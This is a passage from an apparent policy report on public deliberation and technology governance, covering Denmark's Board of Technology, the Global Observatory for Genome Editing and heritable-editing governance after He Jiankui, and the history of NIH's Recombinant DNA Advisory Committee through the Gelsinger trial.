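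Behnke made the same complaint about the Danish conferences, saying that the invited speakers mostly agreed with one another, so everyone knew in advance how the conference would end. Rahbæk Møller answered that the speakers at the events he had attended held very different views and argued strongly. He added that members of parliament had often been free to join the preparations but had rarely bothered. They could have corrected a list of speakers they thought one-sided. This does not refute Behnke, but it suggests an easy remedy, which is to let known opponents check the list of experts before the panel sees it.

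The third weakness was that the law required the board to report to parliament every year but did not require parliament to answer any panel. Parliament could have required a committee to say within a few months which recommendations it rejected and why. This would not have given panels the power to bind anyone. There is a good reason to deny them that power, since voters can remove members of parliament but not panel members. Without a duty to reply, a panel's influence depended on whether a member of parliament happened to find its report useful.

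### The end of the state grant

In November 2011, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the national research reserve and to fund part of the increase by ending the board's grant. The grant covered 3.5% of the increase. The government at the time included the Social Democrats and the Social Liberals, who had written the original proposals for such a board.

Within three days, EPTA (2011) protested in an open letter to every member of parliament that the closure could cut Denmark off just as parliamentary technology assessment was becoming a global network. The letter did not change the decision. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the committee that examined the abolition bill praised the board's independence, impartiality and fresh thinking, but recommended passing the bill unchanged. Haarder,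 whose research programme had given the board its extra money in 1987, was on the committee.

EPTA blames the board's closure on a growing divide between left and right in Danish politics, which reduced demand for independent assessments that both sides could use. The closure did not depend on accusations of bias like those Republicans had made against the American office. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply in the previous five years, and falling demand seems a better explanation than the saving, which was tiny. But closing the board was an old idea. In the 1987–88 session, a Conservative had told Folketinget that the state should stop paying, and that the organisations that wanted technology assessments should take responsibility for them.

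In 2012 the Conservatives got roughly what they wanted. The board became a foundation on 20 June, as it had proposed. The research minister was happy for the foundation to work for parliament or the parties, but only on specific requests that they paid for. The foundation had to rely on project funding from sources such as the European Commission, local governments and charities, and it expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year.

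This changed who set the agenda. Under the 1995 law the governors could pick a subject and spend the grant on it, whereas the foundation must first find someone willing to pay. It planned rules to keep funders at a distance from the projects they finance. Such rules may well protect its conclusions, but they do not help with a subject that no funder wants examined.

### One day, many countries

Klüver had already started World Wide Views, a method for consulting citizens in many countries at once. It has reached more than 80 countries, according to newDemocracy's *Episode 4* (2020). The first round, in 2009, was on global warming, and a second, in 2012, was on biodiversity.

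These consultations work very differently from a consensus conference. In 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries met on the same day, in groups of around a hundred. They received the same briefing material, discussed it at small tables and voted on the same prepared questions. The organisers could then compare the answers across countries and present them to negotiators at that year's United Nations climate conference.

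The larger numbers partly resolve the objection about small panels, but they make the framing problem worse. A Danish panel of 14 could decide that the organisers had asked the wrong question and replace it, but a group in one of 38 countries could not, because the results would no longer be comparable. The citizens also did not pick or cross-examine experts, and there was no single parliament to receive the results. Danes can at least press their own members of parliament for an answer, while a vote spread over dozens of countries goes to negotiators who take instructions from their governments. Anyone planning a global citizens' assembly, such as the one proposed for genome editing, has to decide how much of the panel's freedom to give up to keep the results comparable.

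### Work on AI

The foundation has since merged with DeltagerDanmark to form Democracy x, which has about 50 specialists. Its main recent work on AI is a national youth dialogue on generative AI, run with Denmark's Data Ethics Council and the foundation TrygFonden. *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) reports the views of 361 people, nearly all aged 16 to 25, who took part through a digital platform at their schools and colleges.

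About half the participants found generative AI helpful in their education, and 45% described their schooling as pressured and AI as a way to meet deadlines. Some worried that AI was making them lazy. Many wanted to talk about it with their teachers, but the teachers either would not or did not know enough. Half the participants asked for more knowledge and a public position on how to use AI, a fifth asked for clear rules, and a tenth wanted deepfakes banned or regulated. The last figure probably understates support for regulation, since it counts only people who raised the idea in their own words.

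Holm and colleagues say that the group does not represent young Danes. More than 60% of the participants came from one region, Southern Denmark, and three-quarters attended academic upper-secondary schools. The dialogue had no panel to question experts and agree on a text, so it was closer to a large set of written interviews than to a consensus conference. The Danish parliament's children and education committee received the report.

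The work began in April 2024 and the report came out nine months later, in January 2025, just over two years after the release of ChatGPT. At the pace of 2026, the length of task that AI agents can finish would grow more than fivefold in nine months. A new model does not change a finding that teachers avoid the subject, but this growth would matter a great deal for a panel asked whether the latest model is too dangerous to release.

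The Norwegian Board of Technology, a separate body, took a more traditional approach in 2025. For its *Citizen workshop*, it invited 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in public services, including help for people who are having a child, looking for work or in need of mental health support. These subjects suit a citizen panel because the members know the services from their own lives and the disagreement is largely about values. A panel on frontier AI would depend much more on its experts. Many of the best informed work for the companies that build the models, and a Danish or Norwegian panel cannot compel them to attend or share test results.

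## The Global Observatory for Genome Editing

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing is an international project, led by scholars at three American universities, that organises discussion of technologies that can change human heredity. Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha started it in 2020. It has no legal power and, unlike the American and Danish offices, does not advise a legislature. It is a forerunner of the proposed Global AI Observatory.

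Genome editing means changing DNA at chosen points in a cell. CRISPR, a technique that dates from 2012, made this cheap and fairly simple. Doctors already edit some patients' blood cells to treat disease, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. Heritable editing alters an egg, a sperm or an embryo that will become a child, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. Some countries, including Britain and China, let laboratories edit embryos for research as long as nobody uses them to start a pregnancy.

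### Who chooses the questions?

In December 2015, the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on human gene editing. The organisers declared that heritable editing would be irresponsible without proof of safety and effectiveness, proper regulation, and a "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted an international forum to continue the discussion. They did not explain how to recognise such a consensus or who would have to be part of it.

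Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha had already objected that autumn, in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), to biologists taking the lead on genome editing, as biologists had done with recombinant DNA at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. They object mainly that scientists first decide which questions matter, usually questions about safety, and everyone else comments afterwards.

They developed the argument with two dozen colleagues in two papers, both titled *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*. In the first, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues (2018) pointed out that countries have different starting points for debating genome editing. German debate begins with the constitution's commitment to human dignity. Canada's law on assisted reproduction protects "the integrity of the human genome". In the United States, the main regulator can consider only a treatment's safety and effectiveness. An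 international debate confined to safety therefore adopts the American starting point without anyone having argued for it.

Hurlbut and colleagues also thought that even a perfectly safe edit would raise a social question. At present nobody designs anyone else's genes, so in that respect all people are born equal. Many people believe that even a small deliberate change would alter what parents and children owe each other, and laboratory tests cannot establish whether they are right.

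Jasanoff and her colleagues' complaint that the expert bodies were too narrow is only partly fair. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended permitting trials of heritable editing for severe single-gene diseases, under strict oversight. In July 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that heritable editing "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances". According to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, such reports discussed social justice and discrimination as well as safety, and called for extensive public participation. But both bodies reached a view on whether heritable editing could be acceptable before that participation had taken place, which is a good reason to want a different kind of institution.

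### The plan

Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory in *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing*, published in *Nature* in March 2018. They were reacting partly to news that researchers had corrected a mutation in viable human embryos, and warned that well-meant research could lead to a future that humanity "has not assented to and might not want".

The second of the paired papers, by Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues (2018), gave the observatory three tasks:

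- collect the ethical and policy responses to genome editing from around the world and make them public;
- analyse how thinking is developing, and where views agree or conflict;
- hold regular discussions, especially on neglected questions and with people who seldom get a hearing.

Saha and colleagues wanted people to keep returning to the same questions as the science changed. They thought most public consultations were one-off events for a narrow purpose, and that expert groups had been too quick to make judgements on behalf of humanity. The observatory would not give policy advice, define universal principles or try to produce a consensus.

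They were more concerned about the pace of research than this modest list suggests. They rejected the idea of a technological race that leaves no time to discuss where it should lead, and said that consensus might mean temporarily stopping some research until that discussion had happened. But the observatory would have no way to bring about a pause, and a scientist who believed in the race would have no reason to wait.

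The observatory's participants would come from many cultures and disciplines, with strong representation from poorer countries, and would meet regularly. The paper did not specify who would choose them, where the observatory would be based, how many staff it would have or what it would cost. Its 27 authors included prominent biologists, among them George Church and George Daley of Harvard, so the proposal came partly from within science.

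Private foundations funded the observatory. In *Ethics First*, Jasanoff recalled planning a first meeting in Berlin for spring 2020, which the pandemic forced the organisers to replace with online sessions that September. Over the summer, the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity with a long-standing interest in science and religion, had agreed to fund the observatory's launch and its next few years. With foundation money, the observatory can choose its subjects without asking a committee chair, but it depends on grants, much as the Danish board did after 2012.

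### The births of November 2018

Eight months after the proposal in *Nature*, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The father had HIV, and the edit targeted CCR5, a gene the virus uses to enter cells, to make the girls resistant to infection. Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* that safer ways of preventing transmission already existed. The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong.

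Years of deliberation had produced a clear message that nobody should do this yet, and scientists had an informal understanding that they would hold off. There was no penalty for ignoring either. A few American scientists had heard about the plan before the births and did not make it public.

China also had a rule against the experiment. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, trace it to ethical guidelines from 2003, which prohibited clinical use of heritable editing but attached no specific charge or sentence. Violating such rules often led only to a warning or a notice of criticism. China relied on hospital and university ethics committees to review such work, and in this case the committee did not follow the regulations. Members of these committees often hold several other posts at the same institution and have no relevant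 training.

An observatory would almost certainly not have prevented the births. He Jiankui did not need another forum to learn that many people objected, and no forum could have inspected the clinic. But the case supports Jasanoff's complaint in one respect. When the main stated objection to an experiment is that it isn't safe enough yet, a researcher confident in the technique can decide the objection no longer applies.

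The Chinese state responded fairly quickly. In December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The charge was essentially practising medicine without a licence, because editing an embryo for a pregnancy was not yet a crime and was prohibited only by a guideline without a penalty. Legislators added an article on human genes and embryos to the Civil Code in May 2020, and that December, 25 months after the announcement, they made implanting an edited embryo a criminal offence.

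Other parts of the system moved more slowly. China planned a national science ethics committee in 2019 but did not set it up until 2021. The committee's medical branch issued guidelines on genome editing in July 2024. The guidelines forbid clinical research on heritable editing for now. They allow it to be considered later if researchers resolve the safety questions and there is "a broad social consensus", almost the same undefined condition the summit set in 2015. Zou and colleagues also found that several agencies still had overlapping duties and the main rules on assisted reproduction had not changed since 2001.

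Outside China, most governments that had a policy already opposed heritable editing. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) reports a 2020 survey that found 75 countries that prohibit it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permits it. The births in China remain the only publicly known case. Bans are probably part of the reason, but so is the practical difficulty. Heritable editing requires a willing patient, a pregnancy and a fertility clinic, and a state that licenses clinics can intervene through them, whereas a company that has trained a new AI model can release it without any such partner.

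### Was the academies' commission premature?

After the births, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's developers, called instead for an international moratorium and a process to discuss whether heritable editing should ever happen, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of heritable editing.

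The US academies and the Royal Society took up the idea of a pathway and set up an international commission with members from ten countries, which first met in August 2019. In *Rigorous Pathway or Runaway Train?*, the same Californian group complained that the members were mostly scientists and that the meeting had produced no clear instruction to researchers to avoid clinical use.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argued in *The CRISPR Journal* that year that the commission was premature because it was working out how heritable editing could reach patients before anyone had settled whether it should. Once experts have published a route to the clinic, debate tends to be about whether a particular proposal meets the conditions. Their 2018 papers had called for agreement on the questions and participants before any judgement about uses. *Should We Alter the Human Genome?*, a 2020 opinion piece in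 Scientific American, warned that self-government by scientists may let researchers do what they want for a while but is an imperfect way to earn public trust.

There was still a good case for the commission. He Jiankui had just shown that a researcher could proceed while others were still debating. A worldwide conversation about what it means to be human might never reach a conclusion, and laboratories would keep working in the meantime. If another researcher announced that the technique was safe, regulators would need a standard to check the claim against, and many countries lacked the expertise to write their own. Technical standards can also slow a field down. The commission's 2020 report concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do.

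Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, noted that the commission was careful to say it had kept to scientific and technical matters. Scully accepted that nobody can fully separate these from social questions, but thought admitting the limit was a step in the right direction.

The commission seems to have been useful for its own purposes, and Jasanoff and her colleagues were right that it would shape the debate. The commission's and the observatory's kinds of work could have gone on at the same time, but the commission had a mandate and the observatory did not yet exist. The commission published its report in September 2020, the same month the observatory held its first online meetings.

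### The World Health Organization's registry and framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an 18-member committee within weeks of the announcement. Melchor reported in *WHO Releases New Recommendations on Human Genome Editing* that the committee consulted hundreds of people, including religious leaders, patient groups and indigenous peoples. In July 2021 the committee published recommendations and a governance framework for all human genome editing, not only the heritable kind.

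The WHO's work falls between the observatory's and a regulator's. According to BioEdge, its committee gave policy advice in nine areas, including registries, medical travel, and illegal or unsafe research. The committee recommended a confidential way to report misconduct, which could have helped anyone who had heard about He Jiankui's plans and didn't know whom to tell. Because governments belong to the WHO, its recommendations reach health ministries through an official channel, which the observatory lacks.

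But the WHO cannot make anyone comply. According to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (2026), organisations can produce international guidance of this kind faster than a treaty and adjust it as the science changes, but it has little effect unless countries put it into their own law.

The registry, the most concrete part of the system, lists clinical trials that involve genome editing so that outsiders can see who is doing what. Borham and colleagues counted 93 studies registered since 2015, 48 of them since 2021. Registration is voluntary, and no independent auditor checks whether the list is complete.

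A registry can still be more useful than this suggests. He Jiankui entered the trial in a Chinese registry in early November 2018, months after the pregnancy had begun. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found the documents online and broke the story. The entry came too late to protect the twins, but it helped expose the experiment. He Jiankui wanted recognition, however, and an experimenter who preferred secrecy would not register.

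The WHO committee also asked for a review of progress after three years, due in 2024. Borham and colleagues found no published review by the end of 2025. The WHO had taken about 32 months after the births to produce the framework, longer than China took to create a criminal offence.

### From online meetings to a charter

The observatory has done the most on its third task, convening discussion. In *Introducing Perspectives*, Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues describe several years of conversations across countries, professions and international organisations, meant to bring together people who would not normally hear each other's views.

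The largest event was a summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. Scientists, lawyers, public health specialists and civil society groups took part. The program included panels and artistic performances, and anyone could watch online for free. The Templeton Foundation and the McQuillan Institute funded it. The speakers included Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, one of the bodies whose approach the observatory was set up to correct.

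*The CRISPR Journal* published 18 essays from summit participants. Some authors opposed heritable editing outright, while others cared more about getting existing gene therapies to people who cannot afford them. Moses and colleagues found common ground mainly in a wish for broader deliberation. That is a fair result for a body that never promised agreement, but it may partly reflect who attended, since people who accept an invitation to a summit on deliberation are likely to want more of it.

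At the end of the summit, the organising committee called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* gives four principles to guide the charter: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and "reimagine the limits of research". A companion statement, *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff et al., 2025), called for "a new social compact" that would hold science accountable for its part in shaping the meaning of human life.

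The call for a charter is a change of direction. In 2018 the founders said that the observatory would neither define universal principles nor prescribe what anyone should do, and a charter normally does at least one of these. The announcement, as Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reproduced it, promised a global process but named no drafters, deadline or governments willing to sign. Starting from dignity also leaves the hardest disagreement open. Some people think dignity requires that nobody choose another person's genes, while a couple who both carry a fatal mutation may think it requires helping them to have a healthy child. The charter's drafters would have to take a side or find wording that both could accept, and such wording would not guide regulators.

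*Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure* (Schütz, 2025), a response to the summit, supports the project's aims but sees limits in starting from the question of what it means to be human. Schütz wants more attention to practical needs and to the inequalities between countries that shape whose bioethics counts. A patient with sickle cell disease in a country with no gene therapy clinic may reasonably think the discussion should have started with a different question.

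The observatory has been less prominent in collecting the world's policies. Françoise Baylis, a co-author of the 2018 papers, led the widely used 2020 survey of national laws, but that was a separate project. A public, regularly updated record of that kind would probably be more useful to a legislator than another summit.

### South Africa consults after writing the rules

The best evidence for the observatory's original complaint comes from South Africa. In 2024 the country's National Health Research Ethics Council published guidelines with a section setting out a regulated path for research on heritable editing, which the council anticipated might one day lead to births. The council had consulted only research ethics committees. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates protested, and in July 2025 the council withdrew the section.

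The council's critics then got the discussion they had asked for. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports on a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, the start of a wider consultation. Participants discussed the question Jasanoff and Hurlbut would have put first, which was whether the country should allow heritable editing and, if so, under what circumstances and for what purposes.

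Borham and colleagues conclude that even technically sound rules are fragile when the process behind them shuts people out. More than two years after the guidelines appeared, South Africa was back at the beginning of its consultation. Even a year of dialogue beforehand might have been quicker. The critics were objecting to a public body that could withdraw its own text, an advantage the observatory lacks.

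### The embryo-editing companies

In August 2025, less than three months after the Cambridge summit, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company that planned to create gene-edited babies. According to NPR (2025), it was the first company to announce such a plan publicly. Tie told NPR, "We want to be the company that does this in the light", and said the time was right for a conversation about it. Her openness was welcome, but she was inviting public discussion after a company had already been set up to sell the procedure.

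Tie's company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed shortly after it announced a team of scientific advisers in October. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company with similar plans, stopped work in late 2025. According to a *Wired* report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, the companies cited money problems and internal conflict. In March 2026 Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) found that Origin and a rival, Preventive, were still active in May.

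There is no good evidence that the observatory affected any of these decisions. The reported reasons for the closures did not involve public deliberation, and a founder who launched a second embryo-editing company within months had not given up on the idea. The observatory might have made investors or scientific advisers more cautious, but nobody has shown that it did.

The law has had a much clearer effect. Every year since 2015, Congress has attached a clause to a spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Without that review, a company cannot legally run the trial in the United States. USC's *Build-A-Baby* notes that Preventive has looked abroad, including at the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. The company's founder says the work is still preclinical. The clause is crude because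 it forbids the agency even to look at the evidence, and Congress could drop it in any year's negotiations. Some observers told NPR that this might happen under an administration that favours both deregulation and fertility treatment.

Meanwhile the science is improving. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that researchers have used base editing, a newer method that is often better than earlier forms of CRISPR, on human embryos. By September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) was reporting on Origin's tests of its repair technique in cells. If such work succeeds, it will weaken the safety objection that has held the field back, and governments will need to decide whether to allow heritable editing at all. The observatory is better suited to helping them decide than to stopping a company.

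Others now want something stronger than a charter. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules before embryo editing reaches the clinic (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). Such rules would address the problem of companies seeking out permissive countries, if those countries signed.

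### A citizens' assembly for the world

Jasanoff's observatory invites its participants, whereas Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020), in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, proposed a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot. It would have at least 100 members from around the world, selected to vary in nationality, culture, education, age, income, religion and gender. Where possible, members would come from earlier national forums and already know something about the subject.

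The assembly would meet for a week or more. Members would hear experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with facilitators and interpreters, and then write a report together. Unlike in the Danish board's World Wide Views, people from different countries would deliberate together in person. An advisory committee would check that the information given to members was balanced.

Dryzek and colleagues suggested opening with the question "Should there be global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies?" Members who answered yes would then say what the principles should be. The report would not be binding, but it could influence international negotiations, and a documentary film would bring the discussion to a wider audience. Funding would come from bodies with no stake in the technology, such as the WHO, foundations and research councils.

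Dryzek and colleagues' main argument for a lottery is that nobody elects a world parliament, and the campaign groups that fill the gap come mostly from rich countries and appoint themselves. Random selection brings in people with no position to defend. This is an advantage over the observatory, whose organisers decide which neglected voices to invite. But an assembly meets once and judges the science as it stands that week. Dryzek and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested calling new assemblies from time to time. They thought a body like the observatory could continue the discussion in between. George Church put his name to both proposals, which compete for money and attention more than they conflict.

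The organisers hoped to hold the assembly in early 2022, according to CSPO's *Who should have a say on editing DNA?* (2020), an announcement from a policy centre at Arizona State University. The assembly does not appear to have met then or since, and no report from it is known. The format was workable, since in late 2021 other organisers used a lottery to pick 100 people from around the world, who discussed climate change online over several weeks.

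Some of the national groundwork did go ahead. In September 2022, Anna Middleton, one of the proposal's 25 authors, helped to run a British citizens' jury on embryo editing. After four days, most of its 21 members wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. All the jurors had personal experience of such conditions, so they knew better than most people what was at stake. A hundred people chosen at random from around the world might well have reached a different conclusion.

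## Public review of recombinant DNA and gene therapy in the United States

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was a panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. From 1975 it held public discussions of gene-splicing experiments and, later, gene therapy trials. For about two decades it also recommended which experiments and trials NIH should approve, so it combined some of an observatory's work with some of a regulator's. NIH ended this approval role in 1997 and replaced the committee in 2019.

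### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work.

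By the summer of 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his group asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* dates the committee's creation to October 7, 1974.

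About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a day-by-day account of the meeting. Donald Fredrickson was NIH's director when it issued its guidelines in 1976. Berg chose the guests, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the end. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter, which the meeting never formally discussed. It argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and that the pause should continue until the public had a say.

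On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be sued after an accident. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it at noon the next day, with four or five people voting against. Under the statement, work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, but some experiments would still have to wait.

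NIH's new committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. These rules came seven months after the 1974 letter, and the full guidelines followed on June 23, 1976, 23 months after the letter. Twenty-three months is ordinary for a regulator, but the delay mattered less than usual because the most worrying experiments were on hold until the interim rules existed. The pause had no legal force. It probably held because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another, conditions that no longer applied to embryo editing in 2018.

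### Rules attached to research money

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory, for example, needed restricted access, sterilisation equipment and a special system for waste. Biological containment meant working with weakened organisms that would be unlikely to survive if they escaped. Each institution also had to set up a biosafety committee to check the work.

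Congress never passed a law requiring researchers to follow the NIH guidelines. Some government officials wanted to issue them as formal regulations but did not prevail, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). NIH instead made compliance a condition of its grants. In its later form, the condition covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for any such research. Breaking the guidelines in a privately funded experiment could therefore put a university's NIH grants at risk.

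The condition did not apply to companies that took no NIH money and worked with no institution that did. Members of Congress proposed bills to extend the guidelines to private laboratories, but none passed. Many companies submitted their plans voluntarily, partly because they needed NIH-funded hospitals to run their trials.

The condition also worked poorly against someone willing to go abroad. In 1980 an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee's review. The experiments failed, and NIH later barred the researcher from its funding. The penalty was severe for an academic, but it came after the patients had undergone the procedure. A funder would have less power over frontier AI, since the companies that build the largest models don't depend on research grants.

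### Open meetings and looser rules

Scientists dominated the committee at first. Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the late 1970s, ordered NIH to add several non-scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and others protested because they feared lay members would not understand the science. The committee later had up to 21 voting members, most of them scientists, with at least four seats for people who knew about subjects such as ethics, law or public health. Its non-scientists over the years included theologians and university presidents. They widened the discussion, but they were not ordinary citizens like those on the Danish board's panels.

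A 1972 law on federal advisory committees required the committee to announce its meetings, let the public attend and take part, and keep detailed transcripts. Members discussed proposed experiments and recommended whether to approve them, and the NIH director made the formal decision.

The rules started strict and became looser as evidence came in. Many people at Asilomar had worried that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut pathogen. By 1977 specialists had concluded that this was not a serious hazard. NIH made no substantial change to the rules until the end of 1978, then made several major revisions between 1979 and 1983. In 1991 it left oversight of the release of modified organisms into the environment to the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency.

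Researchers therefore spent at least a year under precautions that the evidence no longer supported, and high-containment laboratories were scarce. But the delay would probably have been longer if Congress had written the 1976 rules into law, because it would have had to vote to relax them. Collingridge's advice to choose rules that can easily be reversed applies to precautions as much as to technologies, and a funder's guidelines are easy to reverse.

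### A lay board decides for Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists disagreed publicly about whether it was safe, and the city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments in the city, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the matter, and later extended the moratorium by three months.

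Several people had suggested that the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board include a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents. According to the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected this because it would encourage antagonism. He chose fewer than ten residents, none of whom had done biological research. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, lists among them a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician.

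The board's only task was to judge whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. Its members worked like a jury, hearing both sides. They met twice a week for four months, for a total of more than 30 meetings, compared with three weekends for a Danish consensus conference. On December 21 they reported, without dissent, that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some further precautions.

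The council made the recommendations law on February 7, 1977, after passing 14 of 17 proposed amendments, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required each institution to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff. A new city biohazards committee would review the manual and the research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the worst dispute at the final stage was over who would pay for the committee, which would cost an estimated $11,000 to $24,000 a year.

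The process took seven months from the council's vote to a binding rule, and it impressed people who disagreed about the research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praising the board's "sober judgement", and reports that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

The board added requirements of its own, and a city ordinance, unlike the NIH guidelines, binds a laboratory regardless of who funds its research. A sceptic could say that the board otherwise simply accepted the experts' rules. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, and a lay panel may struggle to tell a polished argument from a correct one. In this case, both the data available at the time and later evidence supported those scientists.

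The board had more effect than most Danish panels because of conditions that another city or country could copy. The council had legal power over the laboratory and had asked the question itself, and the moratorium kept Harvard from settling the matter while the board was still meeting. The board's narrow task also helped, though it left out whether people should want genetic engineering at all. In November 1980 the council revived the board to consider a further question, commercial manufacturing, according to McKibben (1980) in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*.

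### Gene therapy under two reviewers

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a disabled virus as the carrier, or vector. The committee began preparing for it well before anyone was ready to try it under American rules. In 1982 a presidential commission asked for more attention to the ethics, and by 1985 a subcommittee chaired by an ethicist had drafted more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. Few oversight bodies have had their questions ready so early. The committee approved its first trial in 1988, a study that used genes only to mark cells. The first approved treatment of a child followed in 1990.

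The questions covered treatments that affect only the patient. The committee would not accept proposals for heritable changes, so in practice NIH did not fund them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy as well, so most trials faced two federal reviews. The FDA dealt mainly with the sponsor, the person or company responsible for the trial, and had 30 days to let a trial start or put it on hold. Its power came from statute and covered every trial, regardless of who funded it. The law required it to keep what it learned confidential. NIH dealt with the researchers and published their plans, and the committee questioned the researchers in public meetings.

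Public review could make researchers disclose information they preferred to keep private. The researchers on the 1988 study were slow to hand over safety data because they feared disclosure would hurt their chances of publishing the results, and the committee delayed approval until it received the data.

By 1995 the committee had recommended approval of 113 trials, and the feared harm to the wider public had not appeared. Applications were multiplying, and many were nearly identical. An outside panel advised the committee to stop reviewing every trial and concentrate on new kinds. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. After public resistance, NIH kept it but in 1997 ended its role in approving trials, leaving that to the FDA. Researchers still had to submit their plans, and the committee still chose some for public discussion, but researchers could start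 treating patients before that discussion.

### What each body knew before Jesse Gelsinger died

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a partial deficiency of OTC, a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. Many babies with the severe form die. Diet and drugs generally controlled Gelsinger's milder form, although he had been in a coma in December 1998. The next year he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that tested the safety of a vector made from an adenovirus and was not expected to help him. On September 13, 1999, doctors infused the vector into the artery supplying his liver. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction, the first death that investigators attributed directly to gene transfer.

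The advisory committee had approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a long discussion in which members questioned the use of patients with mild disease and the plan to infuse the vector directly into the liver. One reviewer thought the treatment would be more acceptable in children whose lives were in danger. The researchers agreed to infuse the vector into the general bloodstream instead, but kept the adult patients. They argued, with support from a university bioethicist, that adults could give better consent than the parents of dying babies.

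The FDA asked for the liver route again when it allowed the trial in 1997. It reasoned that the vector would reach the liver anyway, and that delivering it there directly might keep it out of other organs. Nobody told the advisory committee about the change.

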